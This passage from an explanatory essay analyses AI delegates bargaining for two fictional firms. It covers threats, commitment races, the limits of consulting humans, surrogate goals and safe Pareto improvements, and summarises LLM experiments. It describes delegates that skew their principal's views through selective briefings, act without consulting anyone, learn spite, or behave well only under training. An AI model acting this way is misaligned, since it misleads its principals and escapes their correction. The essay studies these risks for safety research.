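The method helps Hugh much less, because a crash is ruinous for the driver who threatens it, whereas Marta would lose little by wrecking the cranes. Hugh's delegate can give in at most 20 per cent of the time without making threats profitable. At 19 per cent, Marta expects to lose 0.5 by making a threat. But if she has already committed herself to it, Hugh expects to lose 88.6, only slightly less than the 100 he would lose by refusing every time. Marta's loss from wrecking the cranes would have to rise from 10 to 360 before the delegate could safely give in 90 per cent of the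 time.

The delegate also has to know what carrying out the threat would cost the threatener. If it thinks wrecking the cranes would cost her 40, it will consider it safe to give in 49 per cent of the time, and she will make 14.5 on average. The threatener therefore gains by making her threat look expensive to carry out. Samin advises refusing outright when one knows nothing about the other side's payoffs.

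### Who has to adapt to whom?

Samin argues that intelligent agents would rarely threaten someone who follows this policy, because they would see that doing so isn't worthwhile. He doesn't think it matters who committed first, because the target can respond in the same way whenever the threat was made.

A commenter made this argument against *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, saying that smart agents would solve the problem without special work on bargaining. DiGiovanni replied that this misses the difficulty. Marta would be irrational to threaten Hugh if she knew his policy, but she may have committed to the threat while expecting a different one.

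Another commenter, who invited readers of Samin's post to join the Center's work on the problem, based the objection on symmetry. If Hugh's delegate refuses whatever Marta does, and she adapts, nobody loses anything. If Marta commits herself whatever the delegate does, and it adapts, she gains 40 at Hugh's expense. If neither adapts, Hugh gets −100 and Marta gets −10. Each side therefore wants to be the one that doesn't adapt, and any general argument for Hugh to ignore Marta's commitment is also an argument for her to ignore his. An agreement among many targets to refuse, for example, could still give targets the advantage, but the commenter thinks other considerations could favour the threateners.

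Samin's critics also asked about opponents that can't adapt. Everyone swerves to avoid a boulder rolling towards their car, so a threatener has a reason to seem just as unable to adapt. Samin would swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody set rolling to make him swerve. This rule is sensible, but the delegate can't apply it without knowing where the boulder came from. Marta could leave the threat to a simple program that can't negotiate, much as some companies assign complaints to staff who can't give refunds.

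A related dispute concerns "updatelessness", which roughly means choosing a policy in advance and sticking to it whatever one learns later. This would stop Hugh's delegate from giving in once the threat arrived. But *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* explains that agents who start with different beliefs may choose policies that clash, and that there is no rule, independent of those beliefs, for deciding when to adapt to someone else.

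DiGiovanni's argument is stronger, because a policy can deter only people who know about it or guess it correctly. But the argument doesn't show how often people would guess wrong. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but objects to overconfident arguments for that conclusion.

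Wrong guesses seem especially likely when a delegate is built on human judgement. Marta may expect it to give in because frightened people often do, or because she thinks it is a calculating machine. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents who care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to credible threats themselves. If Marta thinks the delegate is such a coward, but it has learned Hugh's stubbornness, both of them will lose.

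### Locked in before either can look

Two sides can also end up in conflict when neither meant to threaten anyone. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some disputed resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

To see why a careful system might take that risk, say the resource is worth 100, each system can demand either 60 or 40, and a clash leaves each with 20. Demanding 40 is safe, since it fits with either demand from the other side. Let q be the probability that the other system demands 40. Demanding 60 is better on average when

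60q + 20(1 − q) > 40,

which means when q is above one half. If each system thinks the other will probably settle for 40, both demand 60 and both get 20. Neither has made a mistake in its calculations, and each would have accepted 40 if it had known what the other was doing.

Suppose verification takes an hour, and one system commits itself at noon and the other at 12:30. If verification were instant, the later system would have seen the demand for 60 and could have settled for 40. But both systems would also have a reason to rush to commit first, before they had thought it through. Clifton's agenda makes a similar point about transparency in general. A country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device, but being watched also gives the rival more reason to build one.

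Both systems would be safer if each demanded 60 unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni explains why a system might still reject this escape clause. If the other side can see the clause, it can make a high demand and wait for the system to back down. Each system may therefore prefer a commitment with no way out.

DiGiovanni also counts changes to an agent's values or to how it makes decisions as commitments. By that definition, training a delegate can commit its principal even if no one intends it to. If a company trains Hugh's delegate on his angry refusals and can't retrain it for a month, Hugh is committed to refusing for a month. A second company may be doing the same for Marta, and neither company knows what the other has trained until both delegates are in use.

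Making each delegate more faithful to its principal would not prevent this, because both delegates may already be doing what their principals wanted. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that aligning each system is not enough, and that developers can't safely leave the problem to the systems. On this view, developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that come after them, so they should make their systems compatible or build a single system together.

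### What the threat is aimed at

Marta threatened Hugh's cranes, which he needs for other things. Clifton's agenda distinguishes two kinds of threat. The first, like Marta's, is against a delegate's resources or its ability to keep its principal safe and comfortable. The second is against what the principal ultimately values. If Hugh runs the company to pay for the protection of elephants, a threat by Marta to poison a herd would be of the second kind.

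The agenda suggests, with good reason, that threats against ultimate values might be much worse. Hugh can lose at most his whole company, and he can insure the cranes or rebuild them. The harm someone could do to elephants has no similar limit, and a threatener with powerful AI systems might do far more of it than Hugh could make up for. The elephants also have no part in the quarrel. And the more beings Hugh cares about, the more ways there are to threaten him.

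Suppose that carrying out either threat would cost Marta 10, and that Hugh's delegate gives in to 30 per cent of threats against his cranes and 60 per cent of threats against elephants. Marta can expect to make 5 by threatening the cranes and 20 by threatening the elephants, so she would threaten the elephants. A delegate that gives in more readily when its principal cares more about the target will steer threateners towards whatever the principal cares about most.

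If the delegate gave in to only 10 per cent of threats against elephants, Marta would expect to lose 5 by making one, so she would threaten the cranes instead. But the delegate would have to be firmest where refusing could do the most harm. Hugh might well train it to do the opposite, because he would find it hard to give a high score to an answer that got elephants killed.

Raising the cost of the worse threat is less risky. If heavy penalties for poisoning elephants raised Marta's cost from 10 to 60, she would expect no net gain from that threat even if the delegate gave in 60 per cent of the time.

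Secrecy might also help, since anyone can see the cranes but Marta has to find out what Hugh cares about. His values are difficult to hide in a delegate modelled on HCH, because its answers are supposed to reflect his judgement. Letting outsiders inspect the delegate to confirm that it keeps its promises could also reveal them. A more deliberate way to steer threats is to give the delegate a surrogate goal, an extra goal that its principal doesn't mind seeing threatened.

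### Whose reasoning decides the response?

In HCH, how Hugh splits up the problem can change his response to Marta, just as it could change his response to a low offer. Asking a copy whether it is worse to lose 40 or 100 makes him more likely to pay, while asking which policy would leave him best off if competitors could predict it makes him more likely to refuse. Clifton's agenda suggests adding advice on bargaining to the overseers' manual, and that advice would have to cover which of these questions to ask.

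Reward-based training involves two reasoners, an overseer and an agent. An approval-directed agent chooses whatever it expects its overseer, Hugh, to rate most highly. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes this design as failing gracefully, because if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes careless too but doesn't work against him. Hugh and the agent may judge actions differently, and *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) works out whose method determines the agent's choices.

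The methods he compares lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time offers someone a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. She can take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

Evidential decision theory evaluates a choice by what one would expect on learning that one had made it. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, so that choice is worth $900,000 on average, compared with $101,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice brings about. It can't change what is in the closed box, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more. If U is the value of the outcome and a is the action, the two theories maximise

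E[U | a] (evidential) and E[U | do(a)] (causal).

Here E is the expected value, and do(a) treats the action as if it were set from outside, so it carries no information about what the predictor did.

Marta's threat can take the same form. Suppose she has studied a copy of the delegate and predicted, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether it will give in. If she predicted that it would, she has already sent the threat, but the message hasn't arrived. The delegate now chooses its policy. On the evidential view, refusing means a 10 per cent chance of a threat and an average loss of 10, while giving in means a 90 per cent chance and an average loss of 36. On the causal view, the delegate's choice can't affect whether the threat was sent. If the delegate thinks there is an even chance that it was, refusing loses 50 on average and giving in loses 20.

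If Hugh waits to see what he has lost before he scores the delegate, his own decision theory makes no difference, because he already knows the loss and the delegate's choice gives him no further evidence about it. The delegate has to predict that loss before it chooses, so its decision theory determines the policy.

If Hugh scores only the choice, without seeing the outcome, he has to estimate the loss himself. An evidential Hugh gives refusing −10 and giving in −36, while a causal Hugh gives them −50 and −20. The delegate simply picks the higher score, whatever its own theory. Applied to Marta's threat, Oesterheld's result is therefore:

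| | Evidential delegate | Causal delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh scores the outcome | Refuses | Gives in |
| Evidential Hugh scores the choice | Refuses | Refuses |
| Causal Hugh scores the choice | Gives in | Gives in |

All this assumes that the delegate chooses its policy before the message arrives. If it decides afterwards, both theories normally recommend paying 40 to avoid losing 100. Oesterheld allows the single decision in his model to be the choice of a policy, but leaves aside whether agents should choose policies or individual actions.

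Developers who want the overseer's judgement to decide such matters must therefore have him score actions before he learns anything new about the results. Oesterheld acknowledges that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer uses both the action and the outcome, developers need to ensure that he and the agent follow the same decision theory. MONA appears to come close to scoring actions alone, since it rewards each step with the approval it receives at the time. When training rewards outcomes, the agent's response to a threat may depend on a decision theory that nobody chose. Oesterheld leaves open which theory, if any, describes existing learning algorithms.

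The proofs cover one decision by an agent that has finished learning about the world, and an overseer who scores by expected value. A real Hugh might give refusals high scores because he hates bullies, just as people in the ultimatum game turn down insulting offers. If he scored choices, the delegate would learn to refuse, regardless of what either theory recommends.

Training an AI by scoring outcomes could teach it to give in to threats if every exercise began with a threat already made. Giving in would score −40 and refusing −100, and the training data would include no cases in which a firm policy of refusing had prevented the threat.

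## When does consulting the human fail to prevent conflict?

When Marta threatened Hugh's cranes, his delegate replied while he slept. An obvious remedy is to make it wake him first. The case for this remedy has four premises:

1. The delegate is trying to do what Hugh wants.
2. It will therefore check with him before any irreversible step, such as starting a fight or binding itself to a demand.
3. Hugh will refuse to enter a conflict that he has no good reason to want.
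4. The delegate will respect his refusal.

If all four premises hold, the delegate won't drag Hugh into a needless conflict, and a similar delegate won't drag Marta into one. Researchers call the first premise intent alignment. Anyone who accepts the argument can work on intent alignment and expect that work to solve most of the problems with threats and commitments too.

Consultation would catch many mistakes. If a delegate wrongly believed that Hugh would rather lose his cranes than a contract, it would learn otherwise by asking him. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that consultation could still fail to prevent some catastrophic decisions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

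### Conflict that the principal would have rejected

The Center's claim is about unendorsed conflict, meaning conflict the principal would not have approved, on reflection, when the delegate went into service.

Whether a conflict counts as unendorsed depends on the date at which the human's judgement is taken. Suppose Hugh's delegate starts work in January, when Hugh would think a price war with Marta senseless. By December a year of the delegate's briefings has turned him against her, and when it asks whether to start a price war, he says yes. The conflict is still unendorsed, because in January he would have rejected it after thinking it over. If the definition used only his December answer, the consultation would count as a success.

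The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which introduces the same series of posts, words the definition differently, requiring that the conflict come from decisions that none of the principals would endorse after an appropriate process of reflection. A conflict can fit one version but not the other. If Marta would stand by her threat after any amount of reflection, the wrecked cranes don't fit the second version, because one principal endorses her side's decisions. They may still fit the first version if Hugh's delegate refused to pay when he would have wanted it to.

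The Center admits that its definition is vague, since it is hard to say what counts as appropriate reflection. Better-designed delegates can't stop an owner who simply wants to ruin a competitor, so the Center keeps the idea as a way to set such cases aside. It tries to use examples that the principals would obviously reject.

### Two failures at once

If both delegates are trying to do what their principals want, unendorsed conflict requires two failures. First, a delegate lacks some skill that cooperation requires, or misreads what its principal wants from the dispute. Second, consultation fails to stop the conflict.

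Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes some of the skills. Delegates may need to prove how strong they are, or to make convincing promises to keep the peace. They also need ways to make commitments that don't lead to disaster when those commitments clash. For example, two delegates could agree in advance to try a second bargaining procedure if their demands are incompatible, and a third if that fails.

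A delegate may misjudge how bad a particular conflict would be for its principal, Hugh, or how he would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem. Hugh can correct the first mistake in a sentence, but he may have no view on the second. If the delegate asks whether it should commit to demanding 60 per cent of the harbour before Marta's delegate commits to anything, he may well tell it to do whatever it thinks best.

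Consultation is appealing because two failures seem much less likely than one. Suppose the delegate has the wrong idea in one dispute out of ten, and asking Hugh catches the mistake 19 times out of 20. Then only one dispute in 200 goes wrong. But both failures may have the same cause, because a delegate that has misunderstood Hugh may be sure it understands him and see nothing to ask about. If that happens in half the cases where it has the wrong idea, the share of disputes that go wrong is

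0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.0525,

or about one in 19.

Experience with current AI agents makes it reasonable to worry that a bargaining delegate could be confidently wrong. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes how agents fail both when they turn a goal into a plan and when they carry it out. They misinterpret the user's intent, make wrong assumptions and lose context, and these failures are harder to notice when the system runs smoothly. The failures occur in ordinary tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how often a delegate would be confidently wrong in bargaining.

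The principal can be wrong too. Negotiators often make the fixed-pie error of assuming that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. Say Marta needs the harbour in the mornings and Hugh needs it in the evenings. If Hugh thinks of the harbour as a single prize, he will tell his delegate to fight for it, even if the delegate consults him exactly as it should. Clifton warns that a system that learns from human preferences may also fail to correct for biases that make people more prone to conflict than they would endorse.

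### Decisions that come too early

The decisive step may come long before anyone recognises it as decisive. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's scenarios, developers lock in a design that can't solve certain bargaining problems. Suppose Hugh has to choose a delegate in spring. One that outsiders can inspect won't be ready until autumn, and Marta's delegate is already taking his customers. When the developers ask him, he chooses an opaque one.

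Two years later Marta wants Hugh's busiest route. A price war would gain her £60 million if Hugh is short of cash and lose her £20 million if he isn't. He has plenty of cash, but the war would still cost him £35 million, so he offers her a share of the route worth £30 million. If Marta thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he is short of cash, she expects a price war to bring her

0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = £36 million.

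That is more than Hugh would give up to avoid the war. She starts it, she loses 20 and he loses 35, and both would have been better off with his offer.

Ringing Hugh doesn't help. He wants to avoid the war, but to do that he has to convince Marta that he has the money, and he would say he had it even if he didn't. An inspectable delegate might have solved the problem. Clifton describes agents that copy themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and get back only the information they need to reach a deal. Marta's delegate could then learn whether Hugh has the money without learning his other business secrets. But Hugh's delegate can't do this, and Hugh can't replace it in the middle of a dispute.

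Clifton thinks such problems are most plausible early on, when several developers are building powerful systems at about the same time and anyone who stops to make theirs more transparent may fall behind. Early systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict before they are good at anticipating one, and a system that doesn't anticipate a conflict won't consult the human about it.

Sometimes no single step is decisive. If the two delegates keep answering each other's price cuts, each cut is small and reversible, so a rule about irreversible steps never applies. Yet a hundred cuts of 1 per cent, made one per second, would bring prices down by 63 per cent in less than two minutes.

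*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* also objects that people want different things, so delegates that serve them faithfully will clash, and will act far too quickly for existing human procedures to resolve the conflicts. It concludes that only democratic procedures can finally settle them. The objection about speed is sound, but it doesn't require so strong a conclusion. Hugh and Marta could agree that neither delegate may change a price more than once a day, which would leave them time to negotiate or go to court.

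### Advice that changes the person

In the earlier example, the delegate whose briefings turned Hugh against Marta need not have lied to him. He had asked it to keep him informed about the harbour dispute, so every morning it sent him the latest news about her lawyers and prices. It left out the speech in which she praised his company, because the speech had nothing to do with the harbour.

The Center on Long-Term Risk includes this kind of unintentional corruption of human preferences among its scenarios. Hugh's new attitude affects every later consultation about Marta, whereas an overseer who falls for a misleading text may get one question wrong. Asking Hugh more often could make matters worse if each request comes with another briefing.

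Corruption is hard to tell from learning, though. Perhaps Marta did become more dangerous during the year, and Hugh would have approved the price war in January if he had known this. His company could record in January how he would handle a range of imaginary disputes, then compare those answers with his decisions in December. It could also show the full evidence, including whatever the delegate left out, to a colleague who hadn't read the briefings. Neither check would show for certain whether Hugh had been corrupted, but a large disagreement would be a good reason to wait.

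Clifton doesn't expect anyone to solve every difficult problem about bargaining in advance. Clifton hopes that people and their AI assistants can start with good enough ideas to avoid catastrophic early commitments and reasoning that corrupts their later thinking. They would then have a chance to correct their remaining mistakes.

### Nobody left to ask

A delegate can also misunderstand an instruction for years without doing any harm, as long as somebody corrects its plans. Suppose Hugh once told his delegate never to let Marta take the harbour. He meant that it should outbid her, but the delegate thinks he meant that it should stop her by any means. The misunderstanding has done no harm because Hugh reads the delegate's plans and crosses out anything reckless.

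Then an earthquake kills Hugh and his managers. Marta's ships head for the harbour to shelter from the waves, and the delegate, which controls the harbour gates, shuts them out. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the general case, in which a catastrophe leaves overseers unable to stop a well-meaning system from acting on a misunderstanding of their preferences.

Hugh could have told the delegate to take no new action when it can't reach anyone. That is probably a sensible default for most business decisions, but if the gates were already closed, Marta's ships would still be stuck outside. The rule would also give an opponent a reason to cut Hugh's telephone line. A list of other people to consult would be better, provided they don't all work in the same building, where one outage could make them all unreachable.

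### The price of being reachable

Consultation can weaken Hugh's bargaining position even when everything works as intended. This is a deduction from the theory of threats, not a finding about real AI delegates.

If the delegate can reach Hugh, Marta can put pressure on him through it. Her threat to the cranes was profitable if Hugh's side gave in more than 20 per cent of the time. Suppose the delegate gives in to one threat in ten when it decides alone, while Hugh, half asleep at three in the morning, gives in to half of them. If the delegate passes a share c of the threats to Hugh, the probability of giving in is

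0.1(1 − c) + 0.5c = 0.1 + 0.4c.

This is above 0.2 when c is above one-quarter. Marta loses £5 million on average by making the threat if the delegate never asks Hugh, but gains £15 million if it always asks him. Asking Hugh would have the opposite effect if he were firmer than his delegate.

Consulting the human also takes time, which matters when acting first is an advantage. *War as a Commitment Problem* identifies three important kinds of conflict in which the parties can't commit themselves to peace, and one of them is pre-emptive attacks, which arise from this advantage.

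Suppose the harbour is worth £50 million to each company if they share it. If either company seizes the booking system, it ends up with 40 after the lawsuits and leaves the other with 10. Hugh's delegate thinks there is a probability s that Marta's delegate will seize the system within the hour. It can seize the system now and be sure of 40. Or it can spend the hour consulting Hugh, who will tell it not to attack, and expect

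50(1 − s) + 10s = 50 − 40s.

If s is above one-quarter, the delegate does better on average by seizing the system without asking. If Marta's delegate was never going to attack, the seizure starts a conflict that neither principal wanted.

But a delay can also reassure the other side. In this example neither company gains from attacking except out of fear, because a successful attack is worth 40 and leaving each other alone is worth 50. If Marta can verify that Hugh's delegate must wait an hour before it acts, she can safely leave the system alone for that hour. If a successful attack were worth 60 to her, she would have a reason to attack during that hour. Mandatory consultation is therefore safer when both delegates have to wait and each side can verify that the other does.

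### Limiting who can talk to whom

Clifton's research agenda proposes studying how to limit interactions between humans and AI delegates to reduce the risk of threats, but doesn't specify a scheme. One possibility is to stop delegates from contacting each other's principals. Marta's delegate would then deal only with Hugh's delegate, which would pass on the terms of an offer in a standard form and leave out anything meant to frighten him.

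This rule would protect Hugh from a system that may be well practised at pressuring people. It might also deter Marta, provided she knows about it, because her threat would then work only if the delegate gave in, which has a one-in-ten chance of happening. But she could get round the rule by sending the threat to Hugh's daughter.

The less Hugh hears from outsiders, the more he depends on his own delegate's account of them. That is how the briefings turned him against Marta. He might also never learn that she needed the harbour only in the mornings. The two principals could talk directly while their delegates handled the bargaining, but then Hugh could not be sure whether Marta was speaking for herself or using arguments her delegate had written to win him over. Such conversations might work between people who already trust each other, though they probably need the protection least.

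### Leaving the problem to AI assistants

The main objection to working on these problems now is that capable and well-meaning AI assistants could do the research later, and probably much faster. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts much of this objection, and recommends postponing questions that can wait and prioritizing the question of how people should use such assistants to avoid conflict.

Its reply is that some decisions may have to be made before the assistants have done their research. They can probably work out later how two companies should share a harbour, but someone has to decide early whether a new delegate may make binding commitments in its first week, because it may already have made one by the time the assistants have an answer. The assistants will also have learned from human feedback, possibly from people with naive ideas about bargaining. If those people always rewarded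 equal splits, for example, the assistants may assume that an equal split is fair instead of investigating whether it is. This is a convincing reason to do some of the work early, though it doesn't show how much.

The Center counts the bargaining advice for the overseers' manual as part of this early work. That advice might include preventing some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as speculation about what distant superintelligent systems might do. Such rules would need careful wording, because a ban on all reasoning about threats could also rule out surrogate goals.

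The objection also assumes that the assistants will be well-meaning, but the first systems capable of doing this research may already have goals of their own. Clifton suggests that even then, it could help to avoid training that rewards systems for harming one another. Suppose a delegate can either earn 10 while its opponent earns 12, or earn 8 while its opponent earns 3. If the developer rewards only the delegate's own earnings, the delegate will learn to take the 10. If the developer instead keeps whichever delegate earns more than its opponent, training favours taking the 8, which does the opponent more damage. Enough training of this kind might produce a system that aims to make others lose, whatever its other goals.

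Clifton draws here on evolutionary models in which spite can be an advantage, so it is uncertain how strongly the same pressure would affect AI systems. Developers could still remove spite without first solving intent alignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests they would need to do so early, before a system with the wrong goals learns to behave well in training only because its trainers reward good behaviour.

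## Can threats be redirected to something harmless?

Hugh loses most when his delegate refuses Marta's demand and she wrecks the cranes. A surrogate goal is meant to remove that loss without stopping Marta from making threats. It is an extra goal, given to the delegate, that she can threaten without hurting Hugh.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business owner whose rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking him unless he leaves the local market. He tells his delegate to care as much about the rival burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the adverts. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the delegate is as likely to give in as before. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 but the owner's reputation is unharmed.

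Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

### The crane threat again

Suppose Hugh's delegate gives in to Marta half the time. He now tells it to treat her burning £10 million of her own money, which is what wrecking the cranes would cost her, as if she were wrecking them. In millions of pounds, the results are:

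| | Marta threatens the cranes | Marta threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate gives in | Hugh −40, Marta +40 | Hugh −40, Marta +40 |
| The delegate refuses | Hugh −100, Marta −10 | Hugh 0, Marta −10 |
| Average | Hugh −70, Marta +15 | Hugh −20, Marta +15 |

Hugh's expected loss falls from 70 to 20, and Marta's expected gain stays at 15. He still loses the contract half the time, because a surrogate goal doesn't make threats less likely to succeed. The goal would help him even more if Marta were threatening the elephants he cares about.

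Marta has to lose as much by burning the money as she would by wrecking the cranes. If the delegate cared just as much about her humming a tune, she could threaten to hum without losing anything, and so could everyone else. She would gain from making the threat no matter how rarely the delegate gave in.

The delegate must also keep giving in to the harmless threat as often as to the real one. Hugh will be tempted to change this, because he now loses nothing when the delegate refuses. But if the delegate gave in to only 10 per cent of threats to burn money, Marta would go back to threatening the cranes, because she would expect to gain 15 from that and to lose 5 from threatening to burn money.

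When the delegate treats both threats alike, Marta has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the delegate a little firmer about real threats. If it gave in to 48 per cent of threats against the cranes, Marta would expect 14 from threatening the cranes and 15 from threatening to burn money. But she might ignore the surrogate goal and threaten the cranes anyway, and Hugh's expected loss would then be 71.2 instead of 70. DiGiovanni instead describes a delegate that gives threateners a discount. It might respond to a threat to burn £8 million as it would to a crane threat that would cost Marta £10 million, so the harmless threat would bring her 16.

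### Bargaining as if the damage were real

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a term that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. Let p stand for the strategies they would have used, f for a change to those strategies, and Uᵢ for the payoff of party i. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if

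Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p,

and somebody does strictly better for at least one p.

In the crane example, if the delegate gives in with probability p, the surrogate goal saves Hugh 100(1 − p) and leaves Marta no worse off. He gains unless the delegate always gives in, so he doesn't need to know p. If he instead paid Marta to leave him alone, he would have to estimate what her threat was worth.

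Simulated conflict is another example. In the earlier example, two AI systems could each demand 60 or 40 of a resource worth 100, and incompatible demands left each with 20. They could agree to simulate a war if their demands clash, and to honour the result. If they are equally strong, each can then expect 50 from a clash instead of 20. They don't have to agree on a fair split, which is what they might have fought over.

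Both arrangements require the parties to bargain as if the damage were still real. It is strange to ask this of a delegate built on human judgement, because Hugh knows that burned money doesn't hurt him and that nobody dies in a simulated war.

### Teaching a language model to care about burned money

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to harmless "surrogate" threats as they would to real ones. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. In the version with a real threat, the company says that if he refuses, it will spend a certain amount spreading rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it says it will burn the same amount of its own money. The model has to decide whether to give in.

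The researchers first had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour. Some models almost never gave in, which would have made the test trivial because a model that refuses everything already treats both threats alike. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote instructions that produced more varied answers and told the models not to give in to pointless threats.

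They then compared four methods of adding the surrogate goal:

- The simple prompt explained surrogate goals, told the model to adopt one, and gave examples of how to tell surrogate threats from real threats and from situations without a threat.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught a model to answer surrogate threats with the responses that models had given to the matching real threats.
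- The three-step method used separate calls to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the matching real threat, and respond to the translation.
- The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers had fine-tuned a model to do the translation.

The three-step method is a small case of decomposition, and it depends on giving each call only part of the problem. The call that decides whether to give in is told that the company will spread rumours, and its instructions don't mention burned money or surrogate goals. If they included the fact that the real threat was only to burn money, the call might be less likely to give in. Missing context led a low-bandwidth copy of Hugh to put the cake in the bin by mistake, but it is what makes this method work.

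To measure success, the researchers asked each model about each scenario 20 times. Let a be the probability that the model gave in to the real threat before they added the surrogate goal, and b the probability that it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards. They estimated the average of (b − a)² over all the scenarios, correcting for the random variation in 20 answers. For example, if a model gave in to 60 per cent of rumour threats and 45 per cent of burning threats, that scenario would contribute 0.0225. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

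Fine-tuning came closest to a perfect match, the three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. This order held for all the models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. However, GPT-3.5 refused so many of the translations in the three-step method that it produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

### Did the new goal spill over?

A delegate that cares about burned money might start to care about it even when nobody is making a threat. For example, it might spend Hugh's money campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes as a protest. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody was making a threat but the model could prevent money from burning. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house with money inside.

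| Method | Match with responses to real threats | Change in behaviour when money burned without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close to best | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The figures in the last column are rough conversions from squared differences. The three-step method, which changes the model's behaviour only if the detection step finds a surrogate threat, does better on these figures.

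Fine-tuning and the three-step method also barely changed how models responded to real threats, and did not make them give in to pointless ones more often. They had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The simple prompt had less predictable effects. With it, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores stayed about the same, but it refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality.

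These results are a promising start, but the models are old. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. They trained it on about two-thirds of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. It learned better from its own earlier answers than from GPT-4's, though GPT-4 was the stronger model.

The experiment also had no threatener who could choose what to threaten, so it tested whether a delegate can respond the same way to both kinds of threat, not whether rivals would switch to the harmless kind. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer a rival's negative adverts with its own. It isn't clear what the matching response to burned money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later tests could measure how much other agents extract from the delegate with each kind of threat.

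### Would Marta believe it?

A surrogate goal protects Hugh only if Marta believes that his delegate has it. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that he is bluffing and the delegate would ignore burned money. She then expects it to give in to 40 per cent of threats to burn £10 million, so such a threat is worth 10 to her. Threatening the cranes is worth 15, so she threatens them instead.

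Hugh could offer her a discount, but it would have to be large. With that much doubt, she would prefer the harmless threat only if carrying it out cost her less than about £1.7 million. If she thought the chance of a bluff was greater than one in four, even a threat that cost her nothing would be worth less than 15.

She has good reason to be suspicious, because Hugh would do best with a delegate that only pretended to care about burned money. Oesterheld has described a related gap in the theory. A safe Pareto improvement may be better for everyone than their original strategies, but some party may do better still with a third option.

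Hugh might convince Marta by letting her inspect the delegate. DiGiovanni suggests that if Hugh gave it a surrogate goal and then delegated to it fully, Marta might need to verify only the change of goal, not how it would have behaved in many imaginary cases. But full delegation is a demanding condition. If the delegate has to ring Hugh before it gives up the contract, he will tell it to let Marta burn her money. She will foresee this and threaten the cranes instead.

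Surrogate goals therefore conflict with keeping a human in the loop. Hugh could resolve much of it by approving the surrogate goal in advance and agreeing not to overrule it in individual disputes, but he might find that promise hard to keep when he is about to lose a £40 million contract.

### People who feel protected

Principals may bargain harder when a clash can no longer hurt them, just as a driver with good insurance may take less care. In the 60-or-40 example, demanding 60 used to make sense only if the other side was more than 50% likely to demand 40. With a simulated war, demanding 60 brings either 60 or an average of 50, so it is always better than demanding 40.

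Suppose Marta would have demanded 40 and Hugh 60. Once they have agreed to simulate any war, she demands 60 as well, and Hugh's expected share falls from 60 to 50. A safe Pareto improvement can leave him worse off in this way because the definition compares outcomes for the same original strategies, and Marta has changed hers.

They could prevent this by using delegates that bargain as if a clash would still leave them with 20. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes another solution, which doesn't require anyone to care about imaginary losses. The players replace their game with a "token game" in which every outcome is at least as good for both but the incentives are the same.

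Their example is a version of Chicken. If the other driver swerves, daring is worth 5 and swerving is worth 3. If the other driver dares, daring is worth −9 and swerving is worth 1. The token game replaces each payoff v with

0.5v + 2.5,

so 5 stays 5, 3 becomes 4, 1 becomes 3 and −9 becomes −2. Let q be the probability that the other driver swerves. Daring is the better choice in the original game when

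5q − 9(1 − q) > 3q + (1 − q),

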